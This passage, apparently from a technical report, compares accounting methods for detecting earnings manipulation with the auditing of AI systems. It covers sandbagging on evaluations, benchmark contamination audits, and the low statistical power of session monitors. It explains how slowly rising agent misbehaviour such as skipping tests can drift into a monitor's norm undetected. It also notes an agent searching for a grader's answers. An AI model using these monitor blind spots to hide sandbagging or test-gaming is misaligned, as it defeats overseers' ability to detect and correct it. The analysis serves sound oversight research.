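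Low scores are even harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores 20 points below the prediction on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. It may have refused questions that looked harmful, answered in a format the grading program could not read because of the evaluator's prompt, or sandbagged. The evaluator can count refusals and try other prompts. A shortfall that appears only on tests where a high score would lead to restrictions is limited evidence of sandbagging, because those tests also contain the most dangerous-sounding questions, so caution would lower scores on them too.

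| Case | Unusual | Chosen | Self-serving | Intended to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm in a sudden boom | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manager conveying private information | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Agent using a legitimate shortcut | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Low score from poor prompting | Yes | No | No | No |
| Low score from caution | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Low score from sandbagging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
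| Firm inflating earnings as much as all its peers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### When the whole reference population misbehaves

The firm in the last row escapes because its peers have changed the norm. Suppose that the cases in the reference population manipulate by m̄ on average. The fitted norm then approximates g(x) + m̄ instead of g(x). Leaving the other errors aside, the residual of case i is

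rᵢ = mᵢ − m̄

If every firm in an industry inflates its accruals by 3 percent of assets, every residual is zero. An honest firm that joins the industry has a residual of −3 percent and appears to be understating its earnings.

Residuals also can't show which firms misbehaved when only some did. If half the firms inflate accruals by 4 percent of assets and the rest are honest, the norm rises by 2 percent of assets, so the inflating firms have residuals of +2 percent and the honest ones −2 percent. If half the firms instead understate accruals by 4 percent, the honest firms have residuals of +2 percent and the others −2 percent. An industry with two kinds of business and no manipulation could produce the same residuals.

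Manipulation can also change the slope of the norm. Suppose firms report fake receivables equal to 5 percent of their revenue growth. In the hypothetical example, this would raise the revenue coefficient from 0.10 to 0.15, and the accruals predicted for $200 million of growth from $20 million to $30 million. The extra $10 million would then count as normal for any firm growing that fast, including one that had faked it. *Discretionary Accruals* (Jackson, 2018) shows that peer firms' decisions affect the coefficients and therefore a firm's residuals, which can lead researchers to false conclusions about that firm.

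If the developer keeps updating the norm, gradually increasing misbehavior can become part of it. Suppose the share of sessions in which a coding agent skips required tests rises by one percentage point a month, and the developer compares each month with the average of the previous twelve. After the first year, the residual stays at 6.5 points, even when the agent is skipping tests in half its sessions. If ordinary variation is larger than 6.5 points, the monitor may never raise an alarm. This can happen without anyone planning it, though a system that deliberately imitated the norm could exploit it.

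Collecting more data from the same population doesn't solve the problem. The developer needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the population's habits, such as the random guesser in ConStat's reference set or the rerun of Commit0 without the project history.

Accounting has a partial safeguard because accruals reverse, so an expense that a firm hides this year has to appear later. To overstate its income by $10 million every year, a firm would have to be hiding $10 million of bad debts at the end of the first year, $20 million at the end of the second and $30 million at the end of the third. Even if a whole industry did this, the growing total would be hard to conceal. By contrast, a model that copied its answers on one benchmark test loses nothing on the next, so a whole generation of models could go on getting inflated scores.

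Gerakos and colleagues use reversals to look for manipulation, but they still need control firms and don't assume that those firms are honest. They can therefore estimate only how much more earnings management the suspected firms engage in than the control firms do. They note that every empirical test of earnings management has this limitation.

### How much manipulation have accountants found?

In 2013 the accounting professor Ray Ball attacked the belief that earnings management is "rife". "Of course earnings management goes on," he wrote (quoted in Cready), adding that courts had convicted people. But he objected to what researchers infer from their data, and he called the literature "dismally unscientific". As Gerakos and colleagues summarize his argument, the implied amounts of manipulation are implausibly large and many of the assumptions are unreasonable. Academics also claim to find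 distortions that auditors apparently cannot, though auditors have better information and good reason to look. Feng, Shan and Taylor (2017), in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*, report Ball's further point that regulators and prosecutors do not act on these findings.

The argument about size is strong. Feng and colleagues put the average US firm's annual income at around 4 percent of its assets, so reading a residual of 4 percent as manipulation implies that an average firm fabricated its entire profit. The arguments about auditors and prosecutors are weaker, because much earnings management is legal and gives them no grounds to act.

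Some estimates that do not rely on Jones residuals also suggest that earnings management is modest. *Is Earnings Management Really Rampant?* models the trade-off managers face and concludes that it is modest overall, but more common when firms are selling new shares. Gerakos and Kovrijnykh (2013) looked for the pattern that reversals leave in a firm's earnings over time, and estimated median misreporting at 0.7 percent of assets. Firms that had faced SEC enforcement scored higher on their measure, which is some evidence that it detects real misreporting.

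Researchers who defend the usual reading of residuals rely on motives and timing. If accruals are unusually low just when managers benefit from low earnings, any innocent explanation must also account for that timing. Stein and Wang (2016), in *Economic Uncertainty and Earnings Management*, argue that managers may shift earnings from uncertain times to more certain ones. Consistent with this, they found more negative discretionary accruals when financial markets were less certain about a firm's prospects. But an honest manager might also set aside more for bad debts in uncertain times, so the timing alone does not show manipulation.

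A better example is that far more firms report tiny profits than tiny losses. Skeptics have attributed this to how researchers scale and select their data. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) reply that the skeptics' own tests have low power, so their failure to find a jump at zero does not refute earlier results. They also discuss Gilliam and colleagues (2013), who found that the jump disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that tightened corporate reporting. If the jump were an artifact of scaling and selection, that artifact would have had to disappear at the same time.

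In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 78 percent of managers said they would give up long-term value to smooth earnings. This makes manipulation more plausible in general, but it doesn't show that the firms with large residuals are the ones doing it. In 1988, Maureen McNichols helped design the standard comparison of firms with and without a motive to manage earnings. She and Stubben later argued, in *Research Design Issues in Studies Using Discretionary Accruals* (2018), that a correlation between discretionary accruals and a suspected cause is generally not enough to infer earnings management.

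Gerakos and colleagues try to get past the dispute by examining what happens to earnings afterwards. Resutek, one of the three, also co-wrote the study with the 4-cent estimate. The three reason that manipulated earnings must reverse, through later accruals if managers changed an estimate and mainly through later cash flows if managers changed the firm's operations.

They first compared firms whose annual income had risen slightly. The suspects were 3,268 cases in which sales had not grown, and the controls were 19,597 in which they had. Among the controls, an extra dollar of income predicted almost no change in the following year's income. Among the suspects, it predicted a fall of 13 cents. Both cash and accruals contributed to the difference. They then compared a second group of suspects, firms that had exactly met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts or beaten them by a cent, with firms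 that had missed by one or two cents. Income was again less persistent among the suspects, but this time only the accrual part was significant. This is consistent with manipulation, because managers have little time to change a firm's operations in the last weeks of a quarter.

An old objection to the annual comparison is that the suspects' income may be less persistent for ordinary reasons. They were less profitable than the controls, with average income of 2.5 percent of assets against 5.7 percent, and their sales were flat or falling. The quarterly comparison is more convincing because the two groups were only a few cents apart. However, the best-fitting version of the quarterly model assumes an average adjustment of 1 percent of assets. That is about a quarter's profit for an average firm, which leaves the model open to Ball's objection about size.

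Reversals cannot establish intent either. Gerakos and colleagues acknowledge that honest errors in accruals reverse just as opportunistic ones do. The SEC's case against Bausch and Lomb rested on the unauthorized return rights as well as unusual accruals.

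## Power: how large a manipulation must be to show

Bausch and Lomb's accruals alone would probably not have revealed its overstatement. Although the overstatement was large compared with the company's profit, it was small compared with the ordinary variation in a firm's accruals. Researchers can estimate how often a test would catch a manipulation of that size by adding known amounts to real accounts.

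### Seeding real accounts

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995) did this for five models of normal accruals: Healy's average of past years, DeAngelo's figure for the previous year, the Jones model, their own modified version of it, and an industry model. The industry model predicts a firm's accruals from the median accruals of other firms in its industry, without using revenue or plant. They fitted each model to at least ten years of a firm's history and then tested one further year.

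In one experiment they tested 1,000 randomly chosen firm-years (a firm-year is one firm in one year). Some of these firms may have manipulated their accounts, but the chosen year was no more suspicious than the others, so a 5 percent test should have flagged about 5 percent of the firm-years. In another experiment, they added a fixed amount of manipulation to 1,000 random firm-years. They also tested firms with extreme performance and firms that the SEC had taken action against.

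According to Bartov and colleagues' summary of the results, all five models appeared well specified in the random sample but had low power. The modified Jones model had the most power. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney described power as low for manipulations of 1 to 5 percent of assets, the range they considered plausible. An average US firm earns about 4 percent of its assets in a year, so a manager could fabricate a full year's profit and probably go undetected.

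The modified model's advantage depends on how the manager cheats. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney simulated three forms of manipulation: delaying an expense, recording revenue early without the related costs, and recording sales early along with their costs. Suppose a manager wants to add $10 million to earnings, and the revenue coefficient is 0.10, as for the invented firm described earlier. If the firm earns 5 cents of profit per dollar of sales, the third method requires recording $200 million of sales early.

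| Change in $ millions (invented figures) | Delayed expense | Early revenue, no costs | Early sales with costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accruals | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Accruals predicted by Jones | 0 | +1 | +20 |
| Jones residual | +10 | +9 | −10 |
| Modified Jones residual | +10 | +10 | +10 |

In the last column, the Jones model makes a firm that inflated its earnings look as if it understated them. The modified model avoids this because the early sales are all unpaid.

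### A replication, and a mistake in the error margin

Gow and Ding repeated the random-sample and seeded experiments in *Earnings management*, using US accounts from 1950 to 1991. They used a simpler test than the original, and at the 5 percent level it flagged these shares of unaltered firm-years:

| Model | Unusually high accruals | Unusually low accruals |
|---|---|---|
| Healy | 5.0% | 4.7% |
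| DeAngelo | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Industry | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Jones | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Modified Jones | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the rates for the two Jones models. If the true rate were 5 percent, a result as extreme as 90 flags in 1,000 would occur about once in 8 million experiments. At the 1 percent level, the Jones model flagged 3.5 percent of firm-years as high and 4.2 percent as low, so the stricter threshold made the relative error worse.

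The likely cause is the extra uncertainty of predicting a new year. Least squares picks the coefficients that best fit those earlier years, including their accidents, which makes the residuals in those years too small. Suppose that a model has three coefficients and ten years of data, and that the true noise has variance σ². The average variance of the fitted residuals is then

(1 − 3/10) σ² = 0.7σ²

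For a new year, errors in the coefficients add to that year's own noise. If the new year is typical of the earlier ones, the gap between observed and predicted accruals has a variance of about

(1 + 3/10) σ² = 1.3σ²

A test that compares the new gap with the old residuals will flag too many innocent years. With normally distributed noise and these numbers, a nominal 5 percent test would flag about 9 percent of innocent firms, close to what Gow and Ding found. Healy's model does not have this problem because it estimates only an average, and the simple test already accounts for that error.

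Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney avoided the mistake with a method from Salkever (1976). They ran one regression on all the years, with an indicator that equals 1 only in the test year. The coefficient on the indicator is the gap between observed and predicted accruals, and its standard error includes both sources of uncertainty. A developer can make the same mistake by setting an AI monitor's threshold from the sessions used to fit its norm, and can avoid it by using separate innocent sessions to set the threshold.

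In the seeded experiment, power was generally well under 50 percent for manipulations below 10 percent of assets, even though inflated false-positive rates raised the Jones models' measured power. Gow and Ding increased the manipulation in steps of 10 percent of assets, so their curves are only approximate below 10 percent.

### Bausch and Lomb on the curve

The $17.6 million overstatement was about 0.7 percent of Bausch and Lomb's assets, which stood at roughly $2.46 billion a year later. A test on one firm flags a manipulation of that size hardly more often than it flags unmanipulated accounts. With a revenue coefficient of 0.10, the $42.1 million of improper revenue would also have raised the accruals predicted by the Jones model by $4.2 million, leaving $13.4 million in the residual, or 0.5 percent of assets.

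The same events would have produced very large residuals in a monitor that compared each distributor's purchases with its usual sales. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings* (1997), the lens division split its entire stock of about 1.8 million traditional lenses among its distributors and told them to buy it within two weeks. The division itself estimated that some distributors might need up to two years to sell their share. It asked one distributor with a net worth of about $600,000 to buy $2.5 million of lenses.

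But such a monitor would have missed much of the fraud, because the lens program accounted for only $22 million of the improper revenue. The rest came from the Asia-Pacific division, where staff recorded sunglasses as sold when they had only sent them to warehouses, or to customers who had agreed to hold them without paying. The lens shipments may also have had an innocent explanation, since the lens division's president wanted distributors to take over the traditional lenses so that its own sales force could concentrate on disposable ones. A narrow measure gives more power against one kind of manipulation, but its designers have to anticipate that kind.

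### Calculating power

Suppose that innocent firms' residuals follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s, and that manipulation raises a firm's residual by m. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level flags any residual above 1.645s, because 5 percent of innocent residuals exceed that value. Its power is

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the spread s is 10 percent of assets and the manipulation is 2 percent, power is 1 − Φ(1.445), or about 7 percent. The test therefore flags 7 in 100 manipulators and 5 in 100 innocent firms.

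Averaging reduces the noise. If n firms all manipulate by m and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average residual is s/√n, and

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − m√n/s)

With 100 firms the spread of the average is 1 percent of assets, so a 2 percent manipulation is now two standard deviations and power is 64 percent. For 80 percent power, m√n/s has to reach 2.486. Solving for n gives

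n = (2.486 s/m)²

Halving the manipulation therefore quadruples the number of firms needed.

| Manipulation, with a spread of 10% of assets | Power, one firm | Power, mean of 100 firms | Firms needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of assets | 6% | 17% | about 1,260 |
| 2% | 7% | 64% | 155 |
| 5% | 13% | over 99% | 25 |
| 10% | 26% | over 99% | 7 |
| 25% | 80% | over 99% | 1 |

The 10 percent spread is a round number, and the median standard error in Gow and Ding's sample ranged from 7 percent of assets for the Jones model to 13 percent for DeAngelo's. Because n depends on the square of the spread, a test using DeAngelo's model would need more than three times as many firms as one using the Jones model, although part of this difference arises because the Jones model's error margin is understated. Bartov and colleagues compared seven models and found that only DeAngelo's failed to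 distinguish firms with qualified audit opinions even in simple comparisons. A better norm can help a great deal, and Collins and colleagues report high power for quarterly models that allow for the curved relationship between accruals and growth.

Researchers can also gain power by studying firms that probably manipulated a lot, such as those with extreme performance. Guay, Kothari and Watts (1996), whom Bartov and colleagues discuss, objected that choosing such firms also makes it more likely that something other than manipulation caused the result. They also pointed out that comparisons like Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney's depend on assumptions about how managers use their discretion. A seeded manipulation is unrelated to the firm's circumstances, but real managers may inflate accruals in just the years when accruals would otherwise be low. If ordinary causes that the model omits lower a firm's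 accruals by 3 percent of assets and its manager adds 3 percent back, the expected residual is zero, so seeded tests would overstate the power to detect that manipulation.

### Judging one session at a time

An AI monitor that has to decide whether to stop a session is in the same position as a test on one firm. If misbehavior shifts the measured quantity by a fifth of its normal spread, the monitor will catch about 7 percent of it at the 5 percent level. That threshold may also be too loose in practice, because a developer with 10,000 innocent sessions a day would have to review 500 false alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would cut the false alarms to 10 a day, but the monitor would then flag only 0.2 percent of the misbehaving sessions. To catch 80 percent at this rate, the misbehavior would have to shift the measure by almost four times its normal spread.

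The developer could instead average over 100 sessions of the same agent, which raises power to 64 percent if the agent misbehaves in all of them. The average is available only after the sessions have ended, and it does not show which of them were bad. The 64 percent figure also assumes the errors are independent across sessions, which is false if, for example, every session relied on the same faulty tool.

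Averaging works much less well if the agent misbehaves only occasionally. If it does so in 10 of the 100 sessions, the average shift is a tenth as large and power falls back to 7 percent. When a share α of sessions is bad, the number needed for 80 percent power is approximately

n = (2.486 s / αm)²

With α at 10 percent and m at a fifth of the spread, the developer would need about 15,500 sessions. A single session five standard deviations from normal would be obvious on its own, but averaging it with 99 unmanipulated sessions would raise the chance of a flag to only about 13 percent. Averaging is therefore better for detecting small, frequent deviations than rare, large ones, which are easier to detect by testing each session separately.

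### How many questions a contamination audit needs

A benchmark that has partly leaked into a model's training data presents the same problem, because an auditor has to detect a few exposed questions among many clean ones. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) study how many questions that takes in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* They ask whether the model saw any of the questions, whereas ConStat estimates how much contamination inflates a score.

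The auditor records something about the model's response to each question. In their experiments this was usually a version of the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the question's text. A model tends to predict text better if it has trained on it. If clean questions produce responses with distribution P₀, exposed questions produce responses with distribution P₁, and a share α of the benchmark is exposed, a randomly chosen question produces a response from the mixture

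Q_α = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

The model assumes that exposure to some questions does not change how the model responds to the others.

#### A limit on every test

How well any test can work depends on how different P₀ and P₁ are. For a given response, let r be its probability under P₁ divided by its probability under P₀. Shihab and colleagues define separability, ρ, by

ρ² = the average of (r − 1)² over clean questions

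If exposure leaves no trace in the responses, r is always 1 and ρ is 0. They prove that no test with a 5 percent false-positive rate can have more power on n questions than

0.05 + ½ √[(1 + α²ρ²)ⁿ − 1]

Suppose 5 percent of the questions are exposed and ρ is 0.5. No test on 100 questions can then have more than 18 percent power, and no test on 1,000 can have more than 52 percent. Since these limits apply to any analysis of the responses, an auditor who wants more power needs more questions or a more revealing kind of response.

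#### The sample-size formula

Most detectors give each question a single score, and an auditor can compare the average score with that of clean questions. Shihab and colleagues describe the quality of such a score by its efficacy:

e = |mean score when exposed − mean score when clean| / standard deviation when clean

This is the same ratio as m/s for accruals, and it can't exceed ρ. The number of questions needed for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level is therefore approximately

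n = (2.486 / αe)²

With 5 percent of questions exposed and an efficacy of 0.5, αe is 0.025, and n is about 9,900. ConStat used at most 2,000 questions from each benchmark. With 2,000 questions and the same efficacy, the audit would reach 80 percent power only if at least 11 percent of them were exposed.

These figures assume that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. If the auditor estimates it from n₀ clean questions, the effective sample size is

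n_eff = 1 / (1/n + 1/n₀)

This can never exceed n₀, so a small set of clean questions limits an audit's power, just as a short estimation period limits what a Jones test can detect. With 250 clean questions, the number used in most of the experiments, and an efficacy of 0.5, an audit could not reach 80 percent power unless about 31 percent of the benchmark was exposed, however large the benchmark was.

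Efficacy also varies with the material. Shihab and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, on half of a set of texts and used the other half as clean controls. Efficacy was 3.50 on Wikipedia text but 0.59 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. By the formula, detecting 20 percent exposure requires 14 Wikipedia items or more than 440 SQuAD questions, and 250 clean controls cannot provide an effective sample that large.

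The way that a question leaks matters too. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues put SQuAD questions into the training data of a second small model, Pythia-160M, in four different forms. For each form they measured how much training widened the gap between exposed and unexposed questions, relative to a copy of the model trained without them. Treating that gap as the efficacy gives very different sample sizes:

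| What the model saw in training | Average gap | Questions needed if 5% are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and answer | 1.01 | about 2,400 |
| A paraphrase | 0.70 | about 5,000 |
| The text with its words shuffled | 0.44 | about 12,800 |
| Only the answer | −0.01 | No detectable effect |

The amount of text the model saw differed across the four forms, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, an audit with high power against copied questions could have almost none against leaked answers, even though leaked answers might inflate a score just as much.

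#### Where the formula failed

Shihab and colleagues first checked whether efficacy, measured in advance, predicts power. Across six combinations of model and text, it explained 83 to 98 percent of the variation in observed power. But the exposed and clean texts came from different collections, and a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly without using the model, so the tests may have detected differences between the texts more than the model's memory of them.

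They then tested the sample-size formula on single collections split at random, so that the exposed and clean texts were alike. In the first three cases, the formula recommended 30, 8 and 14 items for 80 percent power, but the actual power was 67, 56 and 62 percent. In a larger experiment, it recommended too few items in all nine cases that passed a check on the similarity of the texts. Power in those cases ranged from 1 to 74 percent, and the typical recommendation was about 59 percent of the number needed.

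In the first three cases, the efficacy estimates changed by no more than 35 percent between the planning data and the test data, and the formula still made large errors when the researchers gave it the test-data efficacy, so the estimates were not the main problem. The researchers suspect that the errors came from the normal approximation, which is unreliable for averages of so few items. Their test was also stricter than intended, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.3 percent in these cases instead of 5 percent. They did not test the two explanations separately.

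A small audit can also miss the exposed questions entirely. If 20 percent of a benchmark is exposed and the auditor picks 8 questions at random, there is a 17 percent chance that none of the 8 is exposed. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses only the average shift in the score.

The fix was to simulate the audit instead of relying on the formula. A planning program repeatedly draws scores from items known to be clean or exposed, runs the exact test the auditor will use, and looks for a sample size that gives 80 percent power. It then checks that size on a separate half of the planning data and, if necessary, increases it to 1.5 or 2 times the original. In eight of the nine cases, this gave between 78.5 and 92 percent power, using 1 to 2 times as many items as needed. In the ninth, the program did not recommend a sample size, while the formula recommended 22 items, which gave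 1 percent power.

Declining can be a mistake, as it was when an earlier version of the program declined in a case where the 190 items recommended by the formula gave 99 percent power. But needless caution only makes the auditor miss a useful audit, whereas the formula's failures would have let contaminated models pass audits that were supposed to have 80 percent power.

Shihab and colleagues also devised a lower bound, at 95 percent confidence, on the share of a benchmark that was exposed. The bound never rose above zero in their experiments, even on exposed data. Certifying that 10 or 20 percent of a benchmark was exposed would have required roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each comparison group.

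All of these methods require some items that the model is known to have been trained on and similar items that it was not. The model's developer may be able to supply them, but an outside auditor of a closed model usually can't get them. Without them, the auditor can't estimate efficacy or tell whether a negative result means that the benchmark is clean or that the audit was too weak.

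## Omitted variables: when innocent extremes look suspicious

An audit with too little power misses manipulation, while one whose norm leaves out an innocent cause of the behavior can falsely flag a whole group of firms or AI systems in unusual circumstances.

### The bias in two lines

Suppose that a firm's accruals, y, depend on a cause x that the norm includes, a cause z that it leaves out, manipulation m, and chance u:

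y = bx + γz + m + u

If z is unrelated to x and the reference population is honest, subtracting the fitted norm leaves the suspected firms with an expected average residual of

r̄ = γ(z̄ₛ − z̄ᵣ) + m̄

Here z̄ₛ and z̄ᵣ are the average levels of z among the suspects and in the reference population, and m̄ is the suspects' average manipulation. If nobody manipulated anything, m̄ is zero and the first term remains. The false residual then equals the effect of the missing cause, z, times how much more z the suspects have on average than the reference population.

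Accounting researchers call such a cause a correlated omitted variable. It biases the comparison only if it both affects accruals and differs between the groups. A postal strike that delays customers' payments equally for all firms, for example, causes no bias. If z is related to x, the coefficient on x absorbs part of z's effect, and only the rest reaches the residual. The bias can also be negative, in which case it hides real manipulation.

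### Firms with extreme results

A random sample can't expose this bias because every omitted cause averages about the same in the sample as in the population, so the models that Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested in 1995 could look well specified on random firms. They also sampled firm-years with extreme results. *Earnings management* explains that they ranked firm-years into ten groups by earnings and sampled from the top and bottom groups, then did the same with cash flow. In these samples, all five models flagged "manipulation" more often than their stated error rates allowed.

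Part of the reason is that accruals are earnings minus cash flow. Suppose a customer pays a $10 million bill on January 2 instead of December 30. The firm's earnings for the old year stay the same, but its cash flow is $10 million lower and its accruals are $10 million higher. The group with the lowest cash flow will contain many firms with late-paying customers, and a test may flag them for inflating their earnings. Ranking by earnings has the opposite effect. The group with the lowest earnings will contain many firms that had to write off spoiled inventory or bad debts, which lowers accruals, so a test may flag them for understating their earnings.

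Some firms with extreme results probably did manipulate their accounts, so not every excess flag was false. But researchers usually study firms that are seeking protection from imports, close to bankruptcy or about to sell shares, rather than random firms, and such firms tend to have unusual results.

### Why growth looks like manipulation

Growing firms have high accruals for ordinary reasons. Suppose a toy maker keeps enough inventory to cover 20 percent of the sales it expects next year. If it expects sales to rise from $100 million to $150 million, it buys $10 million of extra inventory now. It has paid for the toys but will not record the cost as an expense until it sells them, so its accruals rise by $10 million. This year's revenue has not changed, so the Jones equation predicts no increase in accruals.

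According to *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices* (Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, 2017), McNichols (2000) was among the first to recognize the problem. She found that firms with higher expected earnings growth tended to have higher accruals, and warned that models that ignore this growth can mislead researchers about earnings management.

Collins and colleagues measured the effect in 203,090 quarterly accounts of US firms from 1991 to 2007. Quarterly studies usually control for the change in sales since the previous quarter, which mostly reflects the season. Collins and colleagues instead used the change in sales since the same quarter a year earlier, along with the ratio of a firm's stock market value to the book value of its equity, which tends to be high when investors expect growth.

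When they sorted the accounts into ten groups by sales growth, average accruals (excluding depreciation) ranged from −0.83 percent of assets in the slowest group to 1.34 percent in the fastest. The relationship was steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. They suggest that fast-growing firms win sales by giving customers longer to pay, so unpaid bills grow faster than sales. For the slowest firms, they point to costs that are slow to be cut when sales fall. This explanation is less clear, since inventory that a firm is slow to run down should keep its accruals up. Whatever the cause, a straight line fitted to this curve leaves positive residuals among the fastest-growing firms and negative ones among the slowest.

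To measure how often this would lead to false accusations, they drew 250 random samples of 200 accounts from the slowest-growing fifth and another 250 from the fastest-growing fifth. They tested the slow samples for understated earnings and the fast ones for overstated earnings, at the 5 percent level. They then added controls for profitability, sales growth and the market-to-book ratio, first assuming a straight-line relationship and then sorting firms into five groups on each measure to allow for a curve.

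| Share of samples flagged | Jones, slow growth | Jones, fast growth | Modified Jones, slow growth | Modified Jones, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 52.8% | 32.0% | 94.4% | 86.0% |
| Straight-line controls | 12.4% | 5.6% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Five-group controls | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The modified Jones model does much worse because it subtracts the change in receivables from the change in revenue. Growth raises receivables, so this subtraction removes part of the model's control for growth.

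If an omitted cause shifts the average residual by μ, and residuals have standard deviation σ, a test on n firms flags the group with probability

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(1.645 − μ√n/σ)

The earlier formula for power also gives the false-positive rate when bias takes the place of manipulation. Among the fastest-growing firms, the Jones residual averaged 0.40 percent of assets, with a standard deviation of 4.72 percent. For a sample of 200 firms, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 33 percent, close to the 32 percent in the simulation. For 1,000 firms, the rate rises to 85 percent.

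These rates depend on the assumption that a random sample of fast-growing firms is innocent. If such firms manipulate more than others, some of the flags were correct. But the toy maker's extra inventory raises accruals whether or not anyone cheats, so fraud is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The low rates in the table's last row were to be expected, because fitting a separate level for each growth group makes the average residual in that group zero. A characteristic that the controls leave out, such as size, provides a harder test. Among the largest fifth of firms, adding the five-group controls raised the modified model's false-positive rate for understated earnings from 3.2 to 23.2 percent. Apparently, two biases had roughly canceled out in large firms, and removing one exposed the other.

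#### Three findings that shrank

Growth is a problem mainly because suspected firms often grow faster than others. Collins and colleagues looked at three events that earlier researchers had linked to inflated earnings. The fastest-growing fifth of firms accounted for 57 percent of acquisitions paid for in shares, 42 percent of sales of new shares by listed companies, and 36 percent of stock splits, in which a company divides each share into several. If growth made no difference, each figure would be about 20 percent.

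They then repeated the earlier tests with and without controls for growth:

| Average unexplained accruals, percent of assets | Stock splits | Sales of new shares | Acquisitions paid in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Jones | 0.531 | 0.578 | 0.665 |
| With controls for profitability | 0.432 | 0.573 | 0.625 |
| With controls for profitability and growth | −0.008 | 0.215 | 0.052 |

Only the figure for sales of new shares remained statistically significant. Growth explained most of the original effect, and profitability little of it. Collins and colleagues estimate that nearly three-quarters of 32 published quarterly studies may have the same problem.

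The controls might remove real manipulation. A firm that books false sales before an acquisition also reports fast growth, so controlling for growth could make it look honest. Collins and colleagues tested their expanded models on firms that later had to restate their accounts, and the models still detected earnings management. The controls therefore do not hide all manipulation, but the acquiring firms might have manipulated their earnings in a way that the controls do hide.

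### Residuals in a second regression

A researcher who measures every relevant cause can still get the wrong answer by using one at the wrong stage of the analysis. Many researchers first regress accruals on their normal causes, then regress the residuals on PART, the indicator for firms with a motive. *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* (Chen, Hribar and Melessa, 2018) shows that the typical version of this procedure biases both the coefficients and their standard errors.

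Suppose that accruals depend on the motive and on growth, z:

y = α + β PART + γz + u

If suspected firms also grow faster, a first regression on growth alone gives growth too large a coefficient, because it picks up some of the manipulation. Less manipulation is then left in the residuals. In large samples, the second regression estimates

β(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in PART that growth explains. If managers with a motive add 2 percent of assets to accruals and R² is a quarter, the two-step estimate is only 1.5 percent.

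The remedy is to put PART and growth into a single regression, which compares firms with and without a motive at the same level of growth. Removing the effect of growth from both PART and accruals before the second step gives the same coefficient.

The error can also go the other way if researchers add controls to the second regression that they left out of the first. Masschelein, in *Generated Independent*, simulated 1,000 datasets in which the true effect was 1. The single regression gave an average estimate of 1.02, and the two-step procedure gave 1.10. The two-step procedure also found a significant effect in 21 percent of datasets, compared with 17 percent for the single regression, so it would have looked like the better method to anyone who didn't know the true effect. When the true effect is zero, the same mistake can produce a false one. Chen and colleagues examined four common research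 settings and found significant bias in many of them.

Jones's original design avoids the biased coefficient because she estimated the norm on earlier years, when PART was always zero, so manipulation in the test year could not affect the estimate. The bias arises when the first regression includes the suspected firms, as it usually does in the industry version. Using a single regression does not correct for unmeasured causes.

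Some researchers ignore the direction of a residual and use only its size. Chen, Hribar and Melessa, in *On the Use of Absolute Residuals as Dependent Variables in Accounting Research*, show that this can make an effect look too large or too small. One cause is a difference in variability between groups. If residuals follow a normal distribution around zero, their average size is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. A group with a standard deviation of 10 has an average absolute residual of about 8, and a group with a standard deviation of 5 has one of about 4, even if neither has manipulated anything. A monitor that measures an AI agent's distance from normal in any direction would likewise tend to give higher scores to agents whose work is unusually varied, even if they had done nothing wrong.

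### An agent that gets the hard tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer suspects that a coding agent misbehaves when nobody is watching, so it compares sessions that engineers supervised with sessions that ran overnight. Its monitor predicts the number of shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in a session from project size, but leaves out task difficulty. An easy task takes 28 commands on average and a hard one takes 32. Engineers like to leave long jobs running while they sleep, so 75 percent of the overnight tasks are hard, compared with 25 percent of the supervised ones.

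The agent behaves the same day and night. But a hard task adds 4 commands, and the share of hard tasks is 0.5 higher overnight, so the average false residual is 4 × 0.5 = 2 commands. Single sessions vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5, so nobody would notice two extra commands in one session. But with 100 sessions, the standard error of the average is 5/√100 = 0.5, which puts the false residual four standard errors from zero.

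| Overnight sessions (invented figures) | False signal in standard errors | Chance of a false accusation at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 11% |
| 25 | 2 | 64% |
| 100 | 4 | 99% |
| 400 | 8 | over 99.9% |

The table assumes the developer has enough supervised sessions to know their average exactly. The p-value for 400 sessions would be tiny, and the developer might take it as overwhelming evidence of misbehavior.

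Adding a rough measure of difficulty may not be enough. If it removes 60 percent of the gap, 0.8 of a command remains, which with 1,000 sessions is again about five standard errors. The developer also has to choose a measure that the agent's misbehavior can't affect. An agent that spends an hour searching for the grader's answers takes longer to finish, so a monitor that measures difficulty by session length would attribute its behavior to a hard task.

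Difficulty, which can also mislead detectors that read a model's internal activity, is only one of the causes that a monitor might leave out:

| Omitted cause | How it could change the number of commands | Why suspects might have more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Hard faults take more attempts | Engineers give the agent hard jobs when they can leave it alone |
| Capability | A stronger agent may need fewer steps, or may persist where a weaker one gives up | Developers watch their strongest models most closely |
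| Programming language | Some languages require an extra step to build the program before each test | One team may write all the security-sensitive code in one language |
| Available tools | An agent without a search tool has to search with shell commands | Restricted sessions offer fewer tools |
| Model version | An update can change an agent's habits | The norm comes from the old version and the suspected sessions from the new one |

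### When the reference texts are different

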